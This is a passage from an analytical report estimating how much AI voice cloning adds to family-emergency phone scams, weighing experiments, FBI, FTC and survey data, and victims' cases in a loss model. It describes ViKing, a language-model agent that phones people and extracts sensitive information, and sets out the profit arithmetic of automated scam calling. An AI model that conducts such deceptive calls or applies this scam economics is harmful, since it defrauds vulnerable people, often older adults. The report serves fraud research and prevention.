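This is the right kind of voice, but the design cannot show how much the voice added. Only one person in each pair received the call, so at most seven people could comply. Even if all seven did, the true compliance rate could be as low as 59%. More importantly, no group got the same call in a stranger's voice, or in the cloned voice from an unknown number. When a phone shows a sister's number, most people assume she is calling before they hear a voice, so the clone only has to be good enough not to change their minds.

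In a real fraud, the call may come from an unfamiliar number, as it did in one account of Sharon Brightwell's call. A cloned voice that succeeds when the call comes from a trusted number may do considerably worse from an unfamiliar one, because a listener who is already wondering who is calling pays more attention to the voice.

Tu and colleagues mention an older experiment in which the callers were people the targets knew. Aburrous and colleagues had female employees phone 50 co-workers who knew them and try to get their online-banking usernames and passwords. Of those called, 32% gave them up, so about two-thirds refused even though the voice was genuine. The experiment had no comparison group of strangers either, and workers may feel freer to refuse a colleague than a crying granddaughter. But the result gives some reason to doubt that a perfect voice clone would make nearly everyone comply,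 since people can recognise a caller and still refuse an unusual request.

### An AI that holds the whole conversation

*Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested ViKing, a system that conducts the conversation itself, whereas the experiments above used AI to voice prepared words. ViKing connects a language model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice so that it can phone a person, listen and answer. It used ready-made voices, not copies of anyone the listener knew.

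The researchers recruited 240 people online and asked each to play an employee of a fictitious company who had access to sensitive and harmless information. ViKing phoned them and tried to get the sensitive information. The participants were in four groups, which received progressively more explicit warnings about phone fraud.

ViKing got sensitive information from 52% of participants. It succeeded with 77% of those who had no warning and 33% of those who had the strongest warning. About 68% of participants found the conversation realistic, and they were more likely than the others to disclose information.

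These rates are much higher than those in Tu's experiment, and the role-play probably explains most of the difference. The participants had agreed to take a call, so nearly everyone answered, and the secrets they gave away belonged to a fictional company. Some may also have inferred from a strong warning how the researchers expected a sensible employee to behave. Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to real life. Their experiment also had no human caller for comparison, so the 52% does not show whether AI makes phone fraud more or less successful.

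ViKing is more relevant to the later part of a family-emergency call, where a stranger keeps the victim on the line, than to the grandson's few words at the start. Software could play that stranger, the supposed attorney, without cloning a real person's voice. It may come to play him well, since *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

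### What an hour of calling earns

Automation changes the number of calls in the loss formula, and that number depends on what each call costs. Heiding and colleagues estimated that a human caller on US wages would lose about $27 an hour. Three of the six AI systems would also lose money, and the other three would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the calling software would take an engineer about 260 hours and cost $16,120 at $62 an hour. The profitable systems would have to call continuously for 226 to 655 days to earn that back.

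Those periods assume one call at a time, day and night. If the software called for only eight hours a day, recovering the cost would take between about two and five and a half years. But a program can make many calls at once, and with 100 lines open for eight hours a day, it would take between 7 and 20 days, as long as the gang had enough numbers to call and each line earned as much as before. The hourly profit looks tiny because it comes from a single line, but adding more lines costs almost nothing in labour.

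The estimate for human callers depends heavily on the US wage. Heiding commented that a Philippine worker paid $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices. If the best AI voice earns about $3 an hour, that worker must bring in more than $5 an hour. By this rough calculation, a US caller who brought in the same amount and still lost $27 an hour would have to cost more than $32 an hour. Whether the same call makes money therefore depends on where the caller lives, and a gang can choose where to hire.

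Criminals may switch to AI voices even where labour is cheap, because they want more calls than they can hire people to make, or voices with a different accent. The West African call centre that switched in 2024 presumably paid far less than US wages.

The amount collected affects a scam's profit more than the caller's wage does. The $9,000 that Susan Donald handed over would pay a caller $32 an hour for about 280 hours. Gangs also ran family-emergency scams for years before cheap voice cloning, and it is hard to believe they were losing money on every hour of calling. Most kinds of phone fraud take smaller sums, so an average across many kinds would not describe these gangs well.

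The cost of calls also seems to be a minor consideration with ViKing. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of a successful attack between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning participants had received. At the corresponding success rates of 77% and 33%, each call cost about 38 cents. If only one call in 500 led to a payment, criminals would spend about $190 on calls per victim.

AI had a clearer advantage in email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding's group calculated that AI made phishing up to 50 times as profitable, and Heiding has said that AI costs less than even scammers in lower-income countries. An email costs almost nothing to send, while a phone call uses minutes of computing time and a phone line, which probably explains the lower profit margins for voice.

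Neither estimate for phone calls includes the extra work of cloning a relative's voice. A person or program has to find a recording of the right relative and connect that relative with the grandparent. If this takes a worker on $2 an hour 15 minutes, it adds 50 cents to a 38-cent call. With $9,000 at stake, the clone would cover its added cost if it produced one extra payment in 18,000 calls. Criminals who are short of money but not of time would therefore adopt cloning even if it barely worked, so their use of it is poor evidence that it works well. Criminals who are short of workers would need a larger benefit, because a worker could spend the same 15 minutes on ordinary calls. The clone would have to raise the success rate enough to make up for those lost calls.

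## What crime reports and documented cases can and cannot show

Crime reports cover real victims and losses, whereas nobody in the experiments could lose money. But the reports have no comparison group, and the victim usually has to guess how the criminals produced the voice.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center keeps the main American collection of such reports. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the center received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with losses of $20.9 billion. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 of those complaints and lost $7.7 billion. The FBI also labelled some complaints as AI-related for the first time. There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of them and lost $352.5 million.

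### What the AI label covers

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it mentions artificial intelligence. That includes cloned voices, but also love letters written by a chatbot or a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. A victim who never suspected that the voice they heard was cloned would not be counted.

AI-related complaints accounted for 1.6% of older people's complaints and 4.5% of their losses. The average loss in these complaints was about $112,000, compared with $38,500 across all complaints from older people. This nearly threefold gap may not be an effect of AI.

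However, investment scams, which have nothing to do with a relative's voice, accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses across all ages. At least 74% of those losses involved cryptocurrency. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI. Older people who complained about it lost an average of $208,000, compared with $1,600 for phishing and spoofing. Any group of complaints that contains a lot of investment fraud will therefore have a high average loss, even if AI added nothing. This is confounding, where a difference between two groups comes from something other than the factor being studied.

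We can partly remove it by comparing complaints within the same type of crime. The FBI breaks down AI-related complaints by crime type only for all ages combined, so these averages, calculated from its counts and losses, include younger people.

| Type of crime | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $224,100 | $123,000 |
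| Tech support | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Extortion | $1,700 | $1,400 |
| All types | $39,900 | $20,700 |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into paying a criminal, often by posing as an executive or supplier. In the confidence and romance category, which includes family-emergency scams, victims who mentioned AI lost about a quarter less than the average.

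The breakdown by type of crime covers 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $799 million. If each had cost the average for its type, the total would have been about $667 million. Actual losses were 1.2 times that, whereas a comparison that ignores type makes these complaints look 2.9 times as costly as the average complaint. Even the 1.2 ratio doesn't measure how much AI increased losses. People who lose a great deal may, for example, write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

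### Five million dollars in distress scams

The FBI's figure for family-emergency scams, which it calls distress scams, is harder to interpret. It appears in a passage on how criminals could use AI, where the FBI reports losses of over $19 million from confidence and romance scams with a likely AI connection. The FBI says this category includes distress scams that use voice cloning, and that victims "claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams".

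The $5 million could cover all distress scams, with cloned calls accounting for an unknown part, or only the scams that victims linked to AI. The wording fits the broader meaning a little better, since the sentence giving the figure doesn't mention AI, and the FBI had published totals for all such scams in previous years. But the figure appears in the AI section, and the FBI doesn't explain how it chose the complaints.

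Even if every victim was 60 or over and cloning caused the entire loss, the reported $5 million would be only 0.06% of what older people reported losing to all crimes.

Some calls that copied a relative's voice may be in other categories, because the FBI assigns each complaint only one type. A fake kidnapping could count as extortion, and a call from a supposed police officer could count as government impersonation. AI-related losses in confidence and romance, extortion, and government impersonation total about $29 million for all ages, or 3% of all AI-related losses. Most of that probably did not involve a copy of a relative's voice.

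Complaints to the FTC show a similar pattern. Among older adults' 2024 reports of losing money to a fraud that began with a phone call, 40% concerned callers posing as businesses, 23% callers posing as the government, and 15% prizes and lotteries, none of which requires a relative's voice.

### Why the trend doesn't show the effect of cloning

The FBI's *2023 Elder Fraud Report* and *2024 IC3 Annual Report* give earlier counts of family-emergency scams. Together with figures from the FBI's July 2021 warning about couriers, these counts form a short series, but they don't all cover the same group of people.

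| Period | Who complained | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to June 2021 | Victims of any age | Over 650 | Over $13 million |
| 2023 | People over 60 | Over 200 | About $2.3 million |
| 2024 | People of any age | 357 | $2.7 million |
| 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Over $5 million |

Losses averaged almost $9 million a year in 2020 and 2021, more than in 2025, even though criminals then had to manage mostly without cheap voice cloning. The near doubling of losses between the last two rows therefore doesn't show that cloning caused the increase. The pandemic may have helped criminals in the earlier years, because many grandparents were isolated and couldn't easily check on their families. The FBI may also have collected the earlier reports differently.

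The rise from 2024 to 2025 also came in a year when many kinds of fraud grew. Older people's complaints of all types rose by 37% and their losses by 59%. Their complaints about government impersonation rose from 4,521 to 8,628, and the losses from $208 million to $413 million. Automated callers may have contributed to the increase in government impersonation, but cloning relatives' voices did not, because a caller posing as a Social Security official has no relative's voice to copy.

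Losses to government impersonation, which does not rely on cloning a relative's voice, roughly doubled, while losses to distress scams rose by slightly less. The comparison is crude because the two frauds may have grown for different reasons, but it shows no sign of an extra rise in distress scam losses due to cloning.

The AI label doesn't help with trends yet, because the FBI has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024. If the 2026 figures are higher, it could be because criminals used more AI, or because more victims had heard of it and mentioned it in their complaints.

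### Deborah Del Mastro's call

Individual cases include details that the totals leave out, but they may not show whether a voice was cloned. On 14 May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California, and said he had her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah. Del Mastro then heard a woman crying and panicking. Del Mastro (2026) wrote "IT WAS HER VOICE" in *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony to a US Senate committee.

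The man claimed to belong to a drug cartel and demanded $20,000. He kept Del Mastro on the phone for five and a half hours, while she and her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico in four payments. About four hours into the call, she heard the voice again, apologising and saying "I love you". When the man said he had released her daughter, Del Mastro rang Sarah, who was at work.

Del Mastro's testimony doesn't mention AI, a recording of the call or any test of the voice. The evidence for a clone is that she recognised her daughter, twice, and had no doubt. News reports and databases of AI incidents treated this evidence in very different ways:

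- Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, reported the cloning as fact, although the police were still investigating.
- Two days later, the headline of Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) was more careful.
- The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* lists the clone as "reportedly" used.
- The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), a software-written entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, calls it "a clear case" of harm from AI.

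The Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) lists a July hearing on AI and fraud against older people, where Del Mastro was a witness. A researcher tallying entries in incident databases would count her call as a cloned-voice scam, possibly twice, although each entry is based on the same mother's recognition of a voice.

She may well have been right. She heard the voice twice, hours apart, and both times it said only a few words that would suit almost any emergency, as one would expect from prepared clips. She also told Good Morning America that she was a Navy veteran and usually very good in a crisis.

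But an actress could have said the same few words while sobbing. The man began by asking who had answered the phone, which is a little odd if he had already cloned the daughter's voice, though he may have wanted to know which family member he had reached. He also asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. A mother who expects to hear a panic attack may be more willing to accept a voice that doesn't sound quite right, just as Susan Donald accepted a cold as the explanation.

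Del Mastro's case also shows that one person's belief can lead someone else to send money. Her husband sent $2,900 of the $5,400. According to her testimony, he didn't know what was happening when she left the house, and he joined her only after she had locked her keys in the car. He sent the first $1,700 before the voice spoke a second time, so he was probably relying on his wife's certainty. A trial that counted only payments by the person who answered the phone would miss his.

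Her loss also depended heavily on how much money the couple had. The man first asked for $20,000, and for the last payment he lowered his request from $2,000 to the $1,200 they had left, so a more convincing voice couldn't have got much more out of their accounts.

### What would count as proof

To prove from the call itself that criminals used a clone, investigators would need a recording to compare with the real person's speech. Even then, a detection program can make mistakes, particularly with a few seconds of sobbing on a phone line. Better evidence would be the audio files on the criminals' computers, records from the company whose software made them, or testimony from a member of the gang. Reports about Brightwell's case include none of this evidence, and neither does Del Mastro's testimony.

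Prosecutions may not show whether a call used a cloned voice either. To convict somebody of wire fraud, prosecutors have to prove a scheme to take money by deception. They don't have to prove whether a person or a computer produced the voice, so they have little reason to pay for a test of it. A case in which criminals' own files showed which calls used clones would be far more useful to researchers than another victim's sincere account.

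### What the scam earned with human callers

Prosecutions do show how much money gangs can take with people doing the talking. The IRS release *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) describes an indictment alleging that the 25 ran a family-emergency scam from call centres in and around Montreal between the summer of 2021 and 4 June 2024. Some posed as a grandchild arrested after a car crash, others posed as the attorney, and a supposed bail bondsman collected the cash from the victim's home. They allegedly took more than $21 million from victims in Vermont and over 40 other states.

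On the last day of that period, Canadian police searched several call centres and found many of the defendants on the phone with older people in Virginia. The release doesn't mention cloned voices. The callers may still have used them, especially towards the end, but the scheme as described needed only callers who could act.

These are allegations, and the 25 defendants are presumed innocent. The Valley News (2025), a local newspaper, reported that courts had sentenced roughly half a dozen others connected to the scheme by October of that year. In May 2026, police in Canada arrested seven more people on related charges, according to the IRS. The Justice Department has linked the call centres to a Canadian man named Zanetti, who was sentenced to more than 15 and a half years. Crews working for him travelled to Pittsburgh in September 2021 and February 2022 to collect money from victims.

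If the $21 million is right, the Vermont network took about $7 million a year, three times the $2.3 million in losses to this kind of scam that people over 60 nationwide reported to the FBI in 2023. Either most victims didn't complain to the FBI, or many of their complaints were filed under another category. The FBI's totals are therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem, whether or not the scammers use cloning.

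The Justice Department's *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme* describes an alleged call centre in the Dominican Republic that convinced older Americans that a grandchild or other close relative was in trouble. Investigators identified over 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and more than $5 million in losses, or about $12,500 a victim. In 2024, 357 people complained to the FBI about emergency scams, fewer than the number of victims identified in this one scheme.

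For comparison, Brightwell lost $15,000 and Del Mastro $5,400. Two cases that reached the news are not enough to estimate the average loss in cloned calls, but they do not suggest that suspected clones bring in sums that human callers could not.

### Asking the public

Surveys reach people who never complain to anyone. A survey by the polling company Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, described in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), estimated that scammers took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025. Of the scams that respondents reported, 12% involved AI or a deepfake (realistic fake audio or video). Gallup found no difference between age groups in how many people fell victim.

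That 12% is more than five times the share of 2025 FBI complaints that mentioned AI, which was 2.2%. Much of the gap could arise because a survey presumably asks respondents whether AI was involved, while a person who complains to the FBI has to bring it up. The 12% also covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people heard a copied voice.

A bigger difficulty is that respondents may not be able to tell whether a voice was cloned. The victim of a family-emergency scam learns afterwards that the relative was safe, but not whether the caller was an actor or a clone. Victims may assume it was a clone because most people have now heard warnings about cloning, and because it may be less painful to believe that a machine copied your daughter perfectly than that you mistook a stranger for her. Victims were sure they had spoken to their real relative even before cloning was cheap, so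 their certainty is weak evidence that a clone was used.

Arshad points out that the 12% may be too low, because victims don't always realise that scammers used AI. The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud. It compares the $632 million in losses that victims linked to AI with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The FBI may be right, but these two figures can't establish it, because the gap would look the same if most of those scams didn't use AI.

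Victims can fail to recognise AI or wrongly suspect it, and even a low rate of false suspicion can greatly distort a survey when few scams use AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 scams used AI and 12 of those victims recognised it. If 10% of the other 980 victims wrongly suspected AI, they would add 98 reports, and the survey result would be 11%. Nearly nine in ten of those reports would be wrong. Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 scams used AI, 40% of those victims recognised it, and nobody else suspected it. The result would be 12%. A survey result of 11% or 12% could therefore come from a true share of 2% or 30%.

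The same problem affects any survey that asks people whether a scammer has ever used a cloned voice on them. To find out how reliable the answers are, researchers would need to verify the voices in a group of scam calls and ask the victims what they thought they had heard.

### The losses that nobody reports

Older adults reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses to the FTC and its partners in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. Its estimate for 2025 is about $13 billion to $119.5 billion.

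The FTC estimates total fraud losses by dividing reported losses by the complaint rates from the study that matched company records to complaints. Those rates are 2.0% for losses under $1,000 and 6.7% for larger ones. For people of all ages, $154 million in reported small losses gives an estimate of $7.7 billion, and $12.6 billion in larger losses gives about $188 billion. The total is $195.9 billion, of which the FTC attributes $81.5 billion to older adults.

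For its low estimate, the FTC assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more complained, so it does not adjust the $11.8 billion they reported. This lowers the total to $31.3 billion, including $10.1 billion for older adults. The range depends almost entirely on the assumption about large losses, which made up 93% of the money people reported losing. The study provides no direct evidence on such losses because it covered only nine cases, all with average losses below $10,000.

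The average reported loss in family-emergency scams is close to that threshold, at about $7,600 in the FBI's 2024 figures and about $12,500 in the Dominican case. The $5 million reported for 2025 could therefore represent actual losses anywhere from $5 million, if complaints include all the money lost, to about $75 million, if they include only 6.7% of it.

Ben Winters, who works on AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, used a higher multiplier for scams in general. In *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026), he put the true cost at 7 to 25 times the reported losses. On that basis, distress scams would have cost $35 million to $125 million in 2025. Even the higher figure is only about 1% of the FTC's lowest estimate of what older adults lost that year. The share would be larger if many victims' complaints are filed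 in the wrong category, which the Vermont case suggests is possible.

Under-reporting also affects the comparison between cloned and ordinary calls if the two groups of victims complain at different rates. Victims who believe a machine fooled them may be less ashamed than those who believe they mistook a stranger for a grandson, and so more willing to go to the police. If a fifth of all victims heard a clone and were twice as likely to complain as the others, a third of the complaints would involve a clone.

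### Victims without a count of calls

Even if every victim complained and correctly reported whether the voice was cloned, the complaints wouldn't show how much cloning raises a scam call's chance of success, because they include very few failed calls. To calculate the ratio between the success rates with and without a cloned voice, we would also need to know what share of all scam calls used one.

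If v is the share of victims who heard a clone and s is the share of calls that used one, the ratio R is

R = [v / (1 − v)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

Suppose 20% of victims heard a clone. If criminals used clones in 20% of their calls, R is 1 and clones made no difference. If they used them in only 5% of calls, R is 4.75. If they used them in 40%, R is 0.375, and clones made calls less likely to succeed. Victims' complaints alone cannot show which of these cases is true.

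Fraudsters' own records could supply the number of failed calls, which complaint databases cannot. If police seized a call centre's list of the people it phoned, with the outcome of each call and whether it used a cloned voice, investigators could calculate the success rates with and without cloning. They would still have to check whether the gang saved its clones for the most promising targets, who might have paid more often whatever voice they heard.

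## Combining the evidence into an estimate of the uplift

Without a call centre's own records, an estimate of the uplift has to combine survey answers, listening tests and complaints to the FBI, which different people collected for different purposes. Some of the inputs are guesses, but the calculation is still useful because it shows how much each guess affects the answer.

The estimate needs two numbers. The success ratio is a call's chance of success with a cloned voice divided by its chance without one. The loss ratio is the total money criminals take when voice cloning is available divided by what they would take without it. Cloning could triple a call's chance of success and barely change total losses if criminals seldom used it.

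Success ratio = 1 + (compliance ratio − 1) × behaviour correction × age correction

Loss ratio = change in calls × [1 + share of calls with a clone × (success ratio × change in amount − 1)]

The effect added by the clone is the compliance ratio minus 1. Both corrections change only this added effect, so if it is zero before them, it stays zero. The loss ratio extends the earlier formula for a gang that has clones for only some of its calls.

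| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | Survey experiment, listening test |
| Behaviour correction | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Odds arithmetic, invented example |
| Age correction | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | Mostly judgement |
| Share of calls with a clone | 3% | 20% | 60% | FBI complaints for the low figure, otherwise judgement |
| Change in amount per victim | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | FBI complaints |
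| Change in number of calls | 1 | 1 | 2 | Growth of a scam that copies no relative's voice |

### The compliance ratio

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the 4,100-person survey, reports that 36.1% of participants would or might comply with the cloned "sister" call, compared with 24.1% for the human police-and-grandmother call. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.5, the central estimate of the uplift.

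The low estimate is 1, meaning no uplift, because the two calls used different stories, which could explain the entire difference in their success. The true figure could be higher than 1.5 because nobody in the survey heard their own sister's voice.

The high case uses a ratio of 2.3 from Tang and Groh's listening test, in which people accepted a clone as the same speaker 59% of the time and accepted a different person as the same speaker 26% of the time. Using this ratio assumes that people convinced by the voice are as likely to pay as people who believe an ordinary caller. *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, a small experiment with relatives and friends, would be the natural source for this input, but it included no calls in another voice, so it can't provide a ratio.

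### From saying yes to paying

People's stated intentions can't be used as a success rate for real calls. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, about 41% said that an attempted scam reaches them every day, and 6% said a scammer had taken money from them in 2025. That is an average of at least 150 attempts and 0.06 victims per adult per year, or about one success in 2,500 attempts. By contrast, 16.5% of people in the voice survey who heard or read an AI scam call said "yes" or "unsure".

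Most of those attempts are texts and emails that people delete unread, so the rate for answered phone calls must be higher than one in 2,500. Experiments also disagree on that rate. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), 6.6% of phone scams succeeded against 48.3% of phishing emails, the reverse of the pattern in the Chicago experiment. People who refused the phone scams usually gave distrust as the reason. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson warned 186 university participants that a scam call would come within three months, and a large fraction still fell for it.

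Errors in people's estimates of their own behaviour distort the ratio between the rates for two calls only if people misjudge themselves more for one call than for the other, and research on intentions and behaviour addresses this only indirectly. In *Using phishing experiments and scenario-based surveys to understand security behaviours in practice*, Rocha Flores, Holm and colleagues (2014) surveyed employees of three organisations about imagined scenarios and also sent them phishing emails. They found no correlation between the two sets of results, though they caution that participants may have interpreted the scenarios in different ways. By contrast, *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* found that people who had responded to real solicitations were especially likely to respond to the ones in the experiments.

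Both studies test whether people's answers match what they do. A survey could fail to predict who will pay and still correctly show that one call works better than another. The studies therefore give reason to distrust the figure of 1.5, but they don't provide a number to correct it with.

Two calculations give a rough range instead. If the survey's odds ratio of 1.78 is what carries over to real calls, and 2% of answered calls with an ordinary voice end in a payment, cloning multiplies the success rate by 1.78 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 1.78) = 1.75. The proportional increase from cloning is then 0.75 rather than 0.5, which is 1.5 times as large.

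The other adjustment lowers the ratio, because the extra people whom a clone convinces are probably warier. In the invented example used earlier, this cut the clone's contribution from 1 to 0.6. Applying both adjustments gives the central correction, 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and applying each one alone gives the ends of the range, 0.6 and 1.5. The 2% and the 0.6 are both assumptions, and they happen to change the ratio in opposite directions, so the central estimate is close to the survey's.

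### Correcting for age

The survey covered adults of all ages. It isn't clear that older people fall for more scams, but if that were the only difference, the success ratio would barely change. Raising the success rate of ordinary calls from 2% to 4% lowers the ratio from 1.75 to 1.73.

How well older people recognise voices matters more. If they accepted a stranger as the same speaker 35% of the time instead of 26%, and a clone 65% of the time instead of 59%, they would be easier to fool with either voice. But the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.9 and the clone's contribution would shrink by about 30%, which is why the low figure is 0.7. The high figure, 1.3, has no firmer basis than the possibility that a grandmother would be more shaken by her grandson's voice than the average survey participant was by a stranger's.

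### How many calls, with how many clones, for how much

Nobody has counted how often criminals can match a recording of a relative to the right grandparent. The FBI labelled 626 of its 23,159 confidence and romance complaints in 2025 (2.7%) as AI-related, which gives a rough low estimate. The true rate could be lower, because many of those complaints probably involve chatbots that wrote love letters, and the figure is a share of victims' complaints rather than of calls.

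The share is probably rising. AARP describes an analysis of 531,000 fraud reports in which Microsoft researchers found that scams victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. Some of that increase must come from victims learning that such scams exist. The central estimate of 20% and the high estimate of 60% are judgements.

The evidence favours no change in the amount each victim loses. Victims who mentioned AI lost less than average in the confidence and romance category. Across all crime types, they lost about 1.2 times as much as expected, so 1.2 is the high estimate.

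The central case keeps the number of calls constant, because extra calls come from automation and not from the copied voice. The high case doubles the number of calls. Older people's complaints and losses from government impersonation roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Automated calling probably explains only part of that growth, but if it explained all of it, gangs running family-emergency scams might double their calls too.

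### Three cases

In the low case, the success ratio is 1 + 0 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 1, and the loss ratio is 1 × [1 + 0.03 × (1 × 1 − 1)] = 1. Voice cloning therefore adds nothing to the effect of the script.

In the central case, the success ratio is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.45, and the loss ratio is 1 × [1 + 0.2 × (1.45 × 1 − 1)] = 1.09.

In the high case, the success ratio is 1 + 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.5. Multiplying by the larger amount per victim gives 4.2, and the loss ratio is 2 × [1 + 0.6 × (4.2 − 1)] = 5.9. Without the doubling of calls, the loss ratio is 2.9.

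If 20 of every 1,000 answered calls end in a payment when an actor plays the grandson, the same calls made with a clone of the grandson's voice would end in 20 payments in the low case, 29 in the central case and 71 in the high case.

The share of losses attributable to voice cloning is 1 − 1 / loss ratio. It is zero in the low case, 8% in the central case and 66% in the high case, rising to 83% if the extra calls are counted. The central share is small mainly because four in five calls do not use a cloned voice.

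These are not confidence intervals. The high case needs every input to be high at once, which is unlikely unless something pushes them up together.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the central case and moves one input at a time from its low value to its high value.

| Input | Range | Success ratio | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance ratio | 1 to 2.3 | 1.00 to 2.17 | 1.00 to 1.23 |
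| Behaviour correction | 0.6 to 1.5 | 1.30 to 1.75 | 1.06 to 1.15 |
| Age correction | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.32 to 1.59 | 1.06 to 1.12 |
| Share of calls with a clone | 3% to 60% | 1.45 | 1.01 to 1.27 |
| Change in amount | 1 to 1.2 | 1.45 | 1.09 to 1.15 |
| Change in calls | 1 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.09 to 2.18 |

The compliance ratio affects the estimate of success per call far more than any other input does. One good comparison between a relative's cloned voice and an actor's would change that estimate much more than better evidence on age would.

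The number of calls affects total losses more than any other input. Heiding and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different route when they placed the main present risk in the economics of automation. The ranking partly reflects how wide a range each input has, and the range for calls is one of the least well founded. But there is a strong arithmetic reason for it, since a clone affects only the calls that use one, while doubling the number of calls doubles total losses.

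### A check against reported losses

Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams in 2025. If all of those scams used a cloned voice, and cloning makes a scam 1.5 times as likely to succeed, then two of every three victims would have paid without it. Cloning would then account for a third of the losses, or about $1.7 million.

The FBI's wording slightly suggests that the $5 million covers all distress scams. If it does, the central share of 8% applies instead, and the figure is about $0.4 million.

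Most victims never report the fraud, so both figures need scaling up. The FTC (2025) estimated that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, which is 4.2 to 34 times the $2.4 billion reported. Applying those ratios to $1.7 million would give $7 million to $57 million.

The top of that range is too high because the $2.4 billion leaves out complaints that reached the FTC through the FBI and losses reported by people who didn't give their age, while the estimate of true losses includes both. The FTC gives older adults' share of losses in each size bracket, so the matching base is 22% of $154 million, plus 28% of $791 million, plus 43% of $11.8 billion, or $5.3 billion. Dividing the low and high estimates of true losses by that base gives multipliers of 1.9 and 15.

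Other sources also give multipliers for underreporting. Gallup estimated losses of $68 billion in 2025, 4.3 times the $16 billion reported to the FTC. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies FBI losses by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. It also cites studies that found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would mean multiplying by 20 to 25.

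| Multiplier | Source | Attributable if every case had a clone | Attributable in the central case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | FTC low estimate, matching base | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 4.3 | Gallup | $7.1 million | $1.8 million |
| 7.1 | Consumer Federation of America | $11.8 million | $2.9 million |
| 15 | FTC high estimate, matching base | $25 million | $6.3 million |
| 34 | FTC high estimate, reported $2.4 billion | $57 million | $14 million |

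The multiplier of 7.1 probably overstates unreported losses because it is based on the share of victims who report, and people who lose more report more often. In Gallup's data, only 13% of victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement, which would suggest a multiplier of nearly 8, but the dollar totals give 4.3.

None of these multipliers comes from family-emergency scams, so applying them here is a rough assumption. Three features of this scam would push the multiplier down. Victims usually learn the truth within hours, when the real grandchild answers the phone. They often have relatives who will help them report it. Many also lose around $10,000 or more, and the FTC's low estimate assumes that everybody reports losses of that size.

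Shame would raise the multiplier, and so would the FBI's practice of filing each complaint under a single type of crime. The prosecutions suggest that these effects are strong. The Vermont network alone allegedly took about three times as much in a year as people over 60 reported losing to this scam in 2023. If the indictment is right, the multiplier was above 3 that year from this network alone, and 1.9 is too low.

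Using 7.1 as a middle value gives a central estimate of about $3 million for the losses that cloned voices caused in 2025. The low estimate is zero. For the high estimate, the multiplier of 15 and the 66% share give about $50 million, and the extra calls in the high case raise it to about $64 million. Even that is about 0.6% of $10.1 billion, the FTC's lowest estimate of what older adults lost to fraud in 2024.

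### Much larger figures from surveys

Companies that sell protection against scam calls publish figures that lead to far larger estimates. BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud calls target consumer cash* reports a January 2025 survey for the call-screening company Hiya, which found that 31% of US consumers had encountered deepfake fraud calls, that more than 30% of those targeted fell victim, and that the average US loss was $539. Applying these figures to the roughly 252 million American adults implied by Gallup's data gives 23 million victims and about $12.6 billion in losses.

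Gallup counted 15.1 million victims of all kinds of scams in 2025. Hiya's figures would mean more victims than that from deepfake calls alone, unless respondents were recalling several years. Hiya's next survey, *State of the Call 2026* (2026), found that one in four Americans say they have received a deepfake voice call.

A McAfee survey has the same problem more obviously. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* reports that one in ten of the survey's 7,000 respondents had received a message from an AI voice clone, and that 77% of those people lost money. No scam experiment has produced a payment rate near 77%. Most likely, people who hang up on a fake grandson never learn whether the voice was cloned and forget the call, so those who remember a clone are mostly people who paid and then worked out what had happened.

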